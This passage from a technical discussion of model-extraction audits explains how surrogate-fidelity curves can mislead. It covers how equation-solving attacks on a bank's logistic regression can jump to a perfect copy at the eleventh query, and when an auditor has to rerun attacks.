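This curve predicts errors of 12.0, 9.1, 7.0 and 5.5 per cent at the four budgets, which are hard to tell apart from the measured errors if results vary by half a point between runs. But a surrogate that followed it would need 12,800 queries to reach 97 per cent fidelity and would never reach 99. Another 4,096 queries would help to show which curve is right, because the straight line predicts that they would reduce the error to 3.0 per cent and this curve predicts 3.8. The owner can send them for almost nothing, so it makes sense to measure as far as possible and extrapolate only the rest.

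The opposite mistake is more dangerous for the bank. An attack that solves for a model's parameters may produce a poor surrogate until it has the last equation it needs, then a perfect one. For a logistic regression with ten features and exact probabilities, this happens at the eleventh query, and the first ten give no sign of it. A curve from one kind of surrogate can't rule out such a jump with another, so the auditor should try a surrogate with the same form as the target before relying on the curve's slope.

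Other breaks come from the queries. An outsider who selects real records can run out of them and has to continue with less realistic inputs, which improve the surrogate less. A region adds a constant amount to the error until a query reaches it, and then the error can drop suddenly. If the bank retrains the model with more features or starts to offer counterfactuals, the auditor has to run the attacks again to measure the new limit.
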